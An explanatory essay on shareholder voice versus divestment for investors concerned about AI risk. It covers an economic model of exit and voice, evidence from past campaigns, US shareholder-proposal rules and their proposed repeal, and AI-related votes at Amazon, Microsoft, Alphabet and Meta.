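# Holding AI company shares to influence them: shareholder voice versus exit

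## The case for holding shares instead of selling them

An investor who objects to a company's conduct can respond with what economists call exit or voice, after a 1970 book by Albert Hirschman. Exit means selling the company's shares, or refusing to buy them, because of that conduct; campaigners usually call it divestment. Voice means using the rights and access that come with a share to change the conduct. Much of it happens in private, as engagement, in which shareholders talk with managers or directors, often under the threat of a vote. The public form is the shareholder proposal, a written request that goes to a vote at the annual meeting and usually does not bind the board. Most trading in a listed company's shares consists of secondary purchases, in which one investor buys from another and none of the money reaches the company.

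Some people who think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm argue that they should own shares in the companies building it. They argue this mostly in posts and comments on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and LessWrong, a related site with a long interest in AI risk. They say that selling a listed company's shares barely hurts the company, while owning them brings a vote and a chance to be heard, so a worried investor who sells gives up influence for nothing. Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal charities, made a more general argument on the EA Forum that shareholders get to talk to directors more or less automatically, while outside campaigners have to fight for that access. Scholars have paid little attention to the AI version, according to the outline of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism* project, so most of the theory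 and evidence comes from work on pollution, apartheid and farm animals.

### How selling is supposed to work

Exit works through the share price. If enough investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the price falls. The company then raises less money from each new share it issues, and this higher cost of capital makes some projects unprofitable. Managers who care about the share price may also change what the company does to win those investors back.

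The weakest part of the case for selling is the assumption that it lowers the share price. If the price falls below what the company's profits justify, investors who don't share the objection buy the shares. John Halstead, in *Is impact investing impactful?*, estimated that prices probably recover within about six months. He added that an industry in which nobody invested would not exist, so there must be a tipping point, though nobody knows where it is. Max Carpendale also reads the empirical research as typically finding short-term effects and no long-term ones. He expects selling to have more effect in less efficient markets such as angel investing, where individuals fund young private companies. In the LessWrong discussion *Ethical AI investments?*, one contributor told a small holder of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta that unless the price moved detectably between the first share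 sold and the last, the effect on AI work would be effectively zero.

Two law professors, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026), likewise call divestment "highly unlikely to affect the targeted activity" in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment*. But they want university endowments to invest for risk and return alone, so their argument supports the forum writers on keeping shares, though not on using them to campaign.

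The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *Analyzing divestment*, took the other side, arguing that the first dollar of divestment is extremely cost-effective. The reasoning is sound for small sales, because an investor with a well-balanced portfolio loses almost nothing by slightly trimming one holding, so even a tiny effect on the company comes at little cost. But the cost rises as the portfolio moves further out of balance, and the effect on the company may still be very small.

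### A model of exit and voice

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a formal model. A "dirty" firm does harm h to the world. It can become "clean" by paying a fixed cost δ, and society gains if h exceeds δ. Each investor puts a weight λ, between 0 (purely selfish) and 1, on the welfare of everyone else. An investor with λ = 0.01, for example, will give up a dollar if others gain more than a hundred. Each of the r investors owns 1/r of every firm, and the harm is spread so widely that no investor notices their own part of it.

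Take voice first. Shareholders get a binding vote on whether a firm should become clean, and each votes for the outcome they want, as if their vote decided the matter. An investor votes yes if

−δ/r + λ[h − (1 − 1/r)δ] > 0.

The first term is the investor's own loss, a 1/r share of the cost. The bracket is the gain to everybody else, which is the harm avoided minus the part of the cost that falls on the other shareholders. As r grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the condition becomes λ(h − δ) > 0. An investor with any positive λ, who cares about strangers even a little, then votes the same way as one who cares about them a great deal. If most investors care even slightly, the majority picks the socially best outcome. As with a tax, every shareholder bears the cost once the vote passes, including those who voted against it, so nobody can free-ride on the generosity of others.

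Exit has no such device. Suppose a fraction μ of investors announce that they will hold only clean firms. Demand for dirty shares drops, and some managers, who want the highest market value, switch. But the selfish investors now find dirty shares cheap and buy more of them. Market values end up only μδ below where they began, and the number of clean firms is

n_c = μN − μ(1 − μ)δ/(γσ²),

where N is the number of firms, γ measures investors' dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of profits. The second term is the offset from selfish buyers. With 100 firms and δ/(γσ²) equal to 50, a 10% divestment produces 5.5 clean firms instead of 10. If a firm would have to spend $1 billion to become clean, the same divestment takes $100 million off its market value, which for a company worth $2 trillion is 0.005%.

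When investors tolerate enough risk that Nγσ² is less than δ, no firm changes until μ, the share of investors who divest, passes 1 − Nγσ²/δ. If Nγσ² is a fifth of δ, four-fifths of all investors have to divest before the first firm responds.

The other difficulty is getting investors to divest. An investor who divests accepts a lower return alone, and in effect pays for most of the clean-up that results. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales show that if λh is below ¾δ for even the most public-spirited investor, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody divests and no firm becomes clean. If h exceeds δ and some investors have λh below ¾δ, no divestment equilibrium reaches the social optimum. *Exit vs. Voice*, their summary for a Harvard Law School forum, adds that at levels of λ close to those seen in experiments, nobody divests in equilibrium unless the harm is extremely large.

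Voice loses its advantage over exit if most investors are purely selfish. With λ = 0, the voting rule reduces to −δ/r, a tiny loss, so the majority votes no and voice achieves nothing. A committed minority can still divest and make a few firms clean. When h is greater than δ, exit therefore does at least as well as voice and sometimes better, though it never reaches the optimum. But some divestment equilibria also exist when h is less than δ, and there the campaign makes firms spend more on prevention than the harm would have cost.

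### A worked example

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of harm to the world. An investor who owns one millionth of the company loses $1,000 if the measure passes, and everyone else gains about $2 billion on balance. That investor votes yes if λ, the weight they give a dollar for others relative to a dollar of their own, is above 0.0000005, so they need only be willing to give up a dollar to bring others two million. A holder of 13% loses $130 million. Everyone else, including the other shareholders who bear the remaining $870 million, gains $2.13 billion on balance, so the large holder votes yes only if λ is above 0.061, about 120,000 times the small investor's threshold.

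Broccardo and colleagues apply the same calculation to a real decision. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have burned PFOA, a toxic waste, for $19 million in present value. Instead, it released the waste into the Ohio River at a social cost of $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont at the time. The calculation is hypothetical, and the economists stress that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.

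| Case | Share owned | Owner's loss | Net gain to others | Votes yes if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety example | one millionth | $1,000 | $2.0 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| AI safety example | 13% | $130 million | $2.13 billion | 0.061 |
| DuPont, small diversified investor | one hundred-millionth | $0.19 | $331 million | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| DuPont, Bronfman family | 20% | $3.8 million | $335 million | 0.011 |

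The pattern matches the argument. The published article gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ for the small DuPont investor, but its own dollar figures give a number a hundred times smaller, which if anything strengthens the argument. Economists usually welcome large shareholders because they monitor management. Here the large shareholder is the obstacle, since they pay so much of the cost of safety.

A small investor has to care more about others to sell than even the 13% holder does to vote for safety. If every firm faced the $1 billion and $3 billion trade-off, nobody would divest unless someone had a λ of at least 0.25, meaning they would give up a dollar to bring others four.

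Somebody also has to pay to put the question to a vote. Broccardo and colleagues suggest a fund that charges its investors for this, and show that people will join if λ exceeds c/(h − δ), where c is the cost per proposal. At $1 million a proposal, the threshold in the AI example is 0.0005, which is low but a thousand times the small holder's threshold for voting yes.

The result assumes that the vote binds the company, whereas most real proposals are only advisory. It also assumes that no single person controls the outcome; the economists exclude companies like Facebook, now Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. A selfish bidder may also buy a clean company and make it dirty again, because each small shareholder does better by accepting the offer. Legal defences against takeovers make this harder in the United States.

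For AI, the model's most doubtful assumption is probably that everybody knows h, the size of the harm. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales suggest in the 2021 working-paper version of *Exit vs. Voice* that disagreement about h can be treated as disagreement about λ, the weight shareholders give to other people's welfare, because the two always appear multiplied together. That is true of the condition for divesting, but the voting rule compares h with δ, the cost of avoiding the harm. A shareholder who thinks the harm is smaller than the cost will vote no however much they care about other people. Investors disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, so a campaign for votes at an AI company has to change beliefs about the risk. The model's reassuring result about faint altruism does not help with that. However, the prospect of a catastrophe large enough to harm shareholders personally would give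 even selfish ones some reason to vote for safety.

### What happened when investors tried

The evidence on divestment is mostly about share prices. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied the campaign against apartheid and, as Broccardo and colleagues report, found no effect on the share prices of South African companies. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) looked at firms entering and leaving the leading socially conscious US share index and found no detectable change in value. Lindset and Nguyen (2020) found a small fall in prices when one very large investor announced that it would drop a set of companies. These findings count against the idea that exit deprives listed companies of capital, though they don't rule out an effect through politics or reputation.

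There is some evidence that engagement changes what companies do. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma studied a campaign that New York City's pension system began in 2014, which pressed companies first to make it easier for shareholders to nominate directors and then to make environmental changes. They used data on individual plants, including air pollution within a mile of them. Animal Ask, citing a 2020 draft of the study, reports that pollution at targeted firms fell by 13% on average. In a 2021 draft, the figures are a 7% fall in carbon emissions and a 19% fall in local air pollution. Only about a third of the engagements went to a vote. The result is encouraging, but the pension system chose its targets, so some of those companies may have been about to reduce pollution anyway. Few investors worried about AI also have the backing of such a large fund.

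Kölbel and colleagues (2019) reviewed four studies of engagement and concluded that investors can change what companies do, especially when the request costs little, the investor is influential and the company has dealt with similar requests before. The first two conditions seem unlikely to hold for AI, because the most important measures may be expensive and the investors asking for them are mostly small. Shareholder support for environmental and social proposals did grow between 2016 and 2021, with the share winning majorities rising from 3% in 2016 to 12% in 2020 and 20% in the first half of 2021.

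Companies may also fail to keep the promises they make to shareholders. In 2012, under pressure from the investor Carl Icahn and the Humane Society of the United States, McDonald's agreed that by 2022 it would stop buying pork from suppliers that keep pregnant sows in narrow crates. When it became clear that the company would miss the deadline, Icahn ran his own candidates for the board, and they got about 1% of the vote.

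The forum writers' favourite example, a 2021 campaign at ExxonMobil, went better. Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the oil company, put up four candidates for its board and won three of the twelve seats. The campaign cost the firm about $30 million. Its votes came from much larger owners, including the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. It won them over with a financial argument, that ExxonMobil had spent heavily for poor returns and had no convincing plan for a world that burns less oil. So a tiny holder can unseat directors when it can show the other owners that they are losing money. But Engine No. 1 never asked shareholders to accept a loss for the sake of strangers, as the voter in the model does. The new directors also did not turn ExxonMobil away from oil, and in 2023 the company agreed to buy the shale producer Pioneer Natural Resources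 for about $60 billion.

### Objections

Owning a company gives the owner a reason to want it to grow. The 13% holder in the example is the extreme case, but several writers on the forums worry more generally that people who own AI shares will start to hope for an AI boom and talk themselves out of their fears. The usual answer is to diversify, since someone who owns a little of everything has little at stake in any one vote. People who buy AI shares because they expect AI to take off can't give that answer. They tend to offer another, known on the forums as mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares soar just when safety work most needs money, and the owner can give the gains away. This may be a good reason to own the shares, but it is unrelated to voice and can conflict with it, because an investor who is counting on those gains has a reason to vote against a safety measure that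 would shrink them.

A second worry is that holding shares looks like approval, while selling them publicly signals disapproval. Broccardo and colleagues call their neglect of this the biggest limitation of their analysis. A shareholder vote makes the news at most twice, when it is announced and when the result comes in. A divestment campaign makes the news every time a famous institution joins, and it can put pressure even on people who give no weight to others' welfare (λ = 0). Their reply is that publicity helps a determined minority whether or not its cause is good. Another reply is that nobody mistakes an investor who files critical proposals for a supporter. But that covers only investors who speak up, and many people who hold AI shares never vote them. Exit has the better case on this point, provided that there is a campaign to join, because one person's quiet sale sends no message.

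Defenders of holding argue that selling shares gives the votes to a buyer who probably cares less about safety. In the model this is close to inevitable. Once public-spirited investors have moved into clean firms, the dirty firms are owned by people who chose not to divest, so a later vote for safety is more likely to fail. Broccardo and colleagues study exit and voice separately, so their results do not include this drawback of exit. But an investor with $10 million in a company worth $2 trillion has only 0.0005% of the votes if every share carries one. If that holding is too small to move the price when sold, it is also too small to swing a vote. Many people also own their shares through funds whose managers do the voting, so their voice consists mainly of choosing a fund that votes as they would.

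By holding, a small investor mainly keeps the standing to raise a question and persuade other owners. This doesn't take many shares. A few thousand dollars' worth can be enough to file a proposal in the United States, Icahn held only about $50,000 of McDonald's when he took on its board, and Engine No. 1 held 0.02% of ExxonMobil. The argument for voice therefore supports keeping a small stake and using it actively. It gives little support to keeping a large stake, and none to investing more in AI companies than the investor otherwise would. Against this, Kölbel and colleagues found that success becomes more likely as the activist's stake grows, and Icahn won only about 1% of the vote with his 200 shares. But a small holder can win the support of pension funds and other large owners, as Engine No. 1 did, without buying more shares. A bigger stake also increases the owner's share of the cost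 of the safety measure they are asking for, as the worked example shows.

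## Amazon and Microsoft, where every share has one vote

Every share in Amazon and Microsoft carries one vote, so no founder can decide a question alone, and a shareholder who persuades enough other owners can win. Shareholders in US companies usually put questions to a vote through Rule 14a-8. It requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy statement, the document that lists everything on the ballot at the annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, adopted the first version in 1942. In September 2026 it proposed to abolish the rule.

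### From filing to vote

The SEC's rule *Shareholder proposals* lets a shareholder file a proposal after holding $2,000 of a company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Investors can't pool their holdings to reach these amounts, though several who each qualify can file together. Each may file one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words, and it must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. The filer must offer times to discuss the proposal with the company, keep the shares until the meeting, and present the proposal there or send someone to do so. In a field that moves as fast as AI, the wait is a bigger obstacle than the dollar amount. Someone who buys $2,000 of Amazon shares in December 2026 can't file until December 2029.

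The company can exclude a proposal on any of 13 grounds. The most disputed is that it concerns "ordinary business", such as hiring or the choice of suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), SEC staff make an exception for significant policy issues, but since February 2025 they have asked whether the issue is significant for the particular company. They also let companies exclude proposals that try to micromanage. Under staff guidance, a company could exclude a request for annual reports on emissions targets in line with the Paris Agreement, because the request imposed a specific method, but it could not exclude a request to report on whether and how it planned to cut emissions. By the same logic, a proposal that Amazon stop training models above a certain size until they pass a named safety test would probably fail. A request for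 a report on how the board oversees the risk of losing control of advanced AI would have a better chance. Filers therefore tend to ask for reports, even when they want a change in conduct.

A company that wants to exclude a proposal must send the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement, and it bears the burden of proof. Until recently, companies also asked SEC staff for a "no-action letter", which said the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The letters were not binding, but most companies and filers accepted them as final. In November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing nearly all such requests, citing the backlog from a government shutdown. A company that claimed a "reasonable basis" for excluding a proposal could now get a letter of no objection without any review of the merits. A month earlier, Microsoft had left out a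 proposal for an independent chair without a no-action letter, after the staff failed to answer its request before the shutdown began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025).

Most proposals lose, but a filer can resubmit one if the last vote was high enough. The threshold is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five calendar years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times. Below it, the company can refuse a similar proposal for about three years. At Microsoft in 2025, a proposal about generative AI and bias against religious or political views won 0.69%, according to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in an investor network's database. Microsoft can now easily keep that subject off the ballot.

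Even a majority vote for a proposal rarely binds the board, because state law gives directors the power to manage the company, and the SEC concluded long ago that most proposals ordering them to act would be improper. About 98% of proposals in a typical year are therefore written as requests. If directors ignore a majority, ISS, one of the two leading firms that advise investors on how to vote, generally recommends withholding votes from them. Its rival Glass Lewis expects a board to respond once support passes 30%. Many filers also withdraw their proposals before the meeting, often in return for a promise from the company. They withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals in 2021, a record. The terms are mostly private, so nobody can measure how much the published votes understate what shareholders achieve.

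### Who casts the votes

Fund managers vote most people's Amazon and Microsoft shares. They rarely file proposals themselves, but the Congressional Research Service quotes a description of mutual funds as "the center of power in corporate governance". The managers face hundreds of proposals a year and mostly follow standard policies, either their own or an advisory firm's. A filer therefore has to write a proposal with those policies in mind as well as the company.

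Fund managers must vote in their clients' best interests. This is a problem for the argument from voice, because a manager votes for millions of people without knowing how much they care about strangers. Some legal commentators argue that a manager who gives up returns for a goal that not all clients share acts illegitimately and may breach a legal duty. It is also unclear whether fund votes match what clients want. An AI proposal that depends on altruism is therefore likely to fail with the voters who matter most, so filers need to argue that the risk also threatens the owners' money.

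Directors face a similar constraint. In Delaware, where about 65% of S&P 500 companies were incorporated in 2024, a board may help outsiders only if doing so also serves shareholders. A Delaware court held in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company, not as investors who also own the rest of the market. Judges give directors wide discretion, and a board could defend costly safety work as protecting the company's long-term value. But directors who openly accepted an expected $1 billion loss to shareholders to spare outsiders $3 billion of harm would probably break the law.

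Raimonde (2026) reported in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* that the largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have also become less willing to support environmental and social proposals. Their votes helped unseat ExxonMobil directors in 2021, and their reluctance now probably hurts an AI campaign more than any weakness in its proposal.

### Amazon

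In the best-supported AI proposal at Amazon, the campaign group As You Sow, Trillium Asset Management and two religious investors asked the company to explain how it will meet its climate commitments given the "massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centres. The board opposed it, arguing that Amazon already publishes enough. The proposal won 20.1% support in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The 2026 figure was the highest for any AI proposal at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta that year, when the average was 7.6%.

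If those are the only two votes on the subject in the past five years, 18.4% is above the 15% threshold and the filers can resubmit the proposal in 2027. After a third vote they would need 25% to file again, so support would have to rise by more than a third. Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that the percentage matters less than the chance to signal concern and educate other investors. That may be true, but there is little sign that the votes have changed Amazon's plans. According to GeekWire, a shareholder at the 2025 meeting asked about reports that the company was pulling back on data centres, and the chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it had no plans to reduce its AI investment.

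Proposals on AI oversight have done worse. Shareholders rejected all eight independent proposals at the 2025 meeting, including one for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights. In 2026 a proposal for an AI advisory council focused on workers won 0.001% of the vote. That figure is hard to accept as a measure of shareholder opinion, since even very unpopular proposals usually do far better. Glass Lewis concludes that investors are reluctant to override a board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

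The climate proposal may have done better because it held Amazon to a promise it had already made. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Raimonde that a board can't claim to be committed to net zero while building plants that create a climate problem, and called the inconsistency bad governance. Investors worried about catastrophic risk could similarly ask a company to account for the safety commitments it has already published, instead of asking it to create a new safety body. Fund managers might not care as much about those commitments as about emissions targets, which are easier to measure.

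Many proposals never reach a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve. SEC staff agreed with the company on five, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went on the ballot. In 2026, when the staff no longer reviewed these requests, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. If each of the seven had had the previous year's one-in-three chance of reaching the ballot, there would have been only about a 6% chance that none did. Glass Lewis thinks the lack of review made a significant difference. But the numbers are small, and Amazon may have challenged only the weakest proposals in 2026, since it challenged fewer.

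Investors and the SEC disagree about the wider effect. Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues, who represent investor groups, argue in their *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* that the change hurt proposals on new issues such as AI, because filers had no earlier staff guidance to cite. They also say that companies were more willing to exclude proposals from small shareholders, who were less likely to sue. According to Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the change "did not create the chaos that many feared", and noted that companies excluded proposals at about the usual rate and that only six filers sued. Both sides cite the six lawsuits, but they are weak evidence for Atkins's view, because a shareholder with $2,000 of stock will rarely pay for a court case, even over a bad exclusion.

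### Microsoft

The main campaign at Microsoft concerns what customers do with the company's cloud and AI services. The filers want a public report on how well Microsoft checks whether customers, including armies, use its technology to violate human rights or the laws of war. The proposal received more than 26% of the vote in 2025, a higher share than the Amazon climate proposal received in either year. A related proposal, on data centres in countries with human rights problems, received more than 27%.

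An order of Catholic nuns and 55 other shareholders have refiled the customer proposal for the meeting on December 8, 2026, according to *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a paper by Investor Advocates for Social Justice that campaigns for the proposal. Together they own more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million for the previous year's 60 filers, but still only about 0.01% of Microsoft. Nearly all of the 26% therefore came from other owners, which supports the claim that a shareholder can get a hearing without buying a large stake.

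Microsoft did change its conduct, but mostly before shareholders voted. Employees had been raising concerns about the Israeli military's use of its services since 2024, but the company's first review failed to identify any misuse. In August 2025 journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud, and workers and activists set up a protest camp at the company's headquarters. A second review confirmed the storage, and in September Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It also opened a channel, "Trusted Technology Review", where staff can report misuse anonymously. In a message published by Boardroom Alpha, a corporate data firm, Microsoft said it was strengthening its human rights checks before signing contracts.

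The press has the best claim to credit for the September cut-off, since Microsoft found the misuse only after journalists had described it. Staff raised the problem first, and the reporting channel looks like a response to them, although Microsoft also fired four workers who had joined the protests. Shareholders also filed their 2025 proposal before the news broke, since the deadline was about the end of June. But they voted on it only after Microsoft had acted, so the vote can't have caused the cut-off.

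The 26% may have had more effect on what followed. Microsoft had promised to share the facts its second review found, and it published a summary in June 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complain that the summary leaves out the method and doesn't address whether the surveillance data helped the army choose targets. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that protest organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military a year after the camp. The shareholders most plausibly made it harder for Microsoft to let the matter drop. A scandal that others had uncovered helped them, and a campaign about future AI catastrophes may have no similar scandal to point to.

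### The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8

On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule entirely. Its main reason is that it now believes the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state law. It also says that many of the original justifications have not held up in practice, and that the federal rule may have discouraged states from writing their own. Atkins has also complained that a few people dominate the system. One person was behind about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the 2025–2026 season, and only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority.

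The legal argument is open to challenge because a federal appeals court in 1947 upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule, though today's courts might take a narrower view. Investors also object to the SEC's economic case. McRitchie (2026) writes in *Lobby Day*, a shareholder advocate's briefing for meetings with Congress, that the agency expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in a company's share price beyond what the market would predict. This is a fair reply on governance, but it doesn't show that proposals about AI or human rights also pay for themselves. Lewis and colleagues warn that without the rule, investors will sue more often and vote against more directors.

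If the rule is repealed, state law and each company's governing documents will determine what shareholders can propose. State courts have rarely ruled on the question. Atkins has suggested that shareholders in Delaware companies may have no inherent right to put non-binding requests to a vote. Boards could set their own conditions in company bylaws, which they can often change without shareholder approval. Some boards might keep a process much like the current one, since large investors could punish those that don't.

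Shareholders might still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting itself, but most owners vote in advance on the company's proxy card. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would also make this route harder by letting management use the proxies it collects to vote on proposals it has left off the card, unless a shareholder opts out by ticking a box. If an investor raised an AI safety proposal at the meeting, management could vote on behalf of everyone who returned the company's card without ticking the box, and would presumably vote no. Ticking the box would only withhold that vote. To vote yes, an owner would have to attend or use a separate card that the investor had paid to send out.

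The SEC also wants to end the public notices in which investors make their case to other shareholders without asking for their proxies. Investor Advocates for Social Justice used one for its Microsoft paper. Small, active shareholders would lose most, because large fund managers would still have their votes on directors and their private meetings with companies.

The comment period on the proposal closed on November 20, 2026. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, was among those asking the SEC to withdraw it. As of December 1 the commission had not held its final vote, which could come before the main round of annual meetings in 2027. McRitchie wants the current rule to cover proposals that shareholders have filed by then.

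Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has filed the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). It may also help people on the other side of American politics, such as nuns campaigning on human rights, keep their place on Microsoft's ballot for another year. But the group won the agreement by filing a proposal, and if the SEC abolishes the shareholder proposal rule, shareholders may not be able to do the same when the agreement expires.

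## Alphabet and Meta, where the founders hold most of the votes

At Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (the parent of Facebook and Instagram), unlike at Amazon and Microsoft, the other shareholders can't outvote the founders. Both Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, meaning that one kind of share, which founders usually keep, carries more votes than the kind the public can buy.

### How the votes divide

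Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5.82 billion Class A shares and 836 million Class B shares for the June meeting. Class B therefore had 8.36 billion of the 14.18 billion votes. Meta has only two classes, and the share counts in its *Proxy Statement* (2026) produce a similar imbalance.

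| Company | Class | Votes per share | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| Alphabet | B | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| Alphabet | C | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |
| Meta | A | 1 | 86.5% | 39.1% |
| Meta | B | 10 | 13.5% | 60.9% |

Alphabet's Class A shareholders hold 41.1% of the votes, so they cannot pass a proposal on their own. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, so together they can defeat a proposal even if every other Class B holder votes with the Class A shareholders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares and has about 61% of the votes.

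Neither of Alphabet's founders holds a majority of the votes alone, so other shareholders have a small chance of passing a proposal, which they lack at Meta. If Page backed a proposal and all the other Class B holders opposed it, it would pass with 55% of the Class A votes. If Brin backed it instead, it would need 60%. Either case would require an open split between the two founders.

An investor who wants influence over Alphabet needs its voting shares, which trade as GOOGL, rather than its Class C shares, which trade as GOOG. Class C holders can watch the annual meeting but can't vote. They also can't file a proposal, because Rule 14a-8 counts only shares with a vote on the matter. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares too. As *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, points out, this lets it issue new shares every year without weakening the founders'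 control.

### The outside vote

Because the founders hold most of the votes, a proposal that most other shareholders support can look unpopular in the published results. Analysts correct for this by estimating the outside vote, which is the result without the founders' extra-vote shares.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* starts from the totals that the company filed with the SEC. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on a proposal about the data used to train AI, and 1.51 billion of them, or 12.2%, were in favour. Without the 8.36 billion Class B votes, support becomes

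1.51 / (12.37 − 8.36) ≈ 38%.

The same subtraction raises support for giving every share one vote from 31.1% to about 96%.

Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so the estimate assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. This gives the highest outside support that the totals allow, although the analysis describes the method as conservative. People other than Page and Brin hold about 880 million Class B votes. If all of those votes had supported both proposals, support among Class A holders would be only 16% on AI data and 74% on equal votes. That is very unlikely, partly because the board opposed both proposals and about a quarter of those votes belong to John Doerr, a director. Equal votes would have a Class A majority even in that case, so that result is more certain than the 38% for AI data.

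Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* (2026) estimates that excluding Zuckerberg's votes raises support at Meta for an almost identical proposal on AI data from 10.2% to 32.9%, and support for equal votes from 26.5% to 85.2%. The Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish its voting results by share class, which would make such estimates unnecessary. The board replied that its disclosures were already sufficient and that most similar companies don't do this. Mr. CorpGov estimates that 64.7% of the outside vote backed the request, while Glass Lewis puts support just short of a majority.

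The AI proposals in 2026 would have failed even without the founders' extra votes, however, because none won a majority of the outside vote at either company. If every Class A and Class B share at Alphabet had carried one vote, the AI data proposal would have won about 31%. The same investors do oppose the board on other matters, and only an estimated 41% of the outside vote supported Alphabet's executive pay. Equal voting rights would give outside shareholders real power, but so far most have sided with management on AI.

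### What the AI proposals asked for

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The 2026 fall came largely from new proposals that won little support. Proposals that returned that year kept most of their support. Excluding abstentions, the vote for the AI data proposal went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. The steeper drop after 2024 may have a similar cause, but it also fits a wider decline in large fund managers' support for social and environmental proposals.

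The 2026 average matches ten proposals. Eight were at Alphabet and Meta, and two were at Amazon, one on climate and one calling for a worker-focused AI council.

| Company | Subject | As counted | Outside vote (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Data used to train AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet | Climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | 23% |
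| Alphabet | Board oversight of AI | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta | Data used to train AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta | Climate commitments | 6.9% | 22% |
| Meta | Personal data from AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |

The filers had little in common politically. The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that won the agreement at Microsoft, filed the AI data proposal at both companies. It wanted a yearly report on the risks that improper use of data poses to the business and to "public welfare", citing past privacy cases such as Meta's €1.2 billion fine in Europe. The United Church of Canada's pension plan asked Alphabet to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. Vancity Investment Management wanted an outside assessment of how Google could reduce the false information its AI produces. Inspire Investing, another conservative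 filer, submitted the water proposal. SOC Investment Group, which has links to organised labour, had a proposal on Alphabet's ballot about immigration policy.

Both boards answered that they already manage these risks and report enough about them. Alphabet pointed to its published AI principles and to more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which a team tried to get its models to produce harmful content. Meta cited its internal risk reviews and the oversight of its audit and privacy committee. A proposal forces a board to defend itself in writing, but much of what Alphabet cited was already public, so shareholders probably learned little.

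None of the ten proposals was about catastrophic risk or the loss of control of AI. The misinformation proposal came closest in tone, with a warning of "epistemic collapse", a world in which people can no longer tell what is true. The phrase "existential threat" also appears in it, but refers to a threat to the generative AI business. Glass Lewis describes similar subjects from earlier years, such as deepfakes, discrimination and AI in advertising, though it gives only examples.

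The results are therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on catastrophic risk. The best guide is probably the proposal on board oversight at Alphabet, which did poorly. Glass Lewis suggests that some investors may have worried about overloading the audit committee. A proposal that let the board choose the responsible committee might do better.

### Whether a proposal can come back

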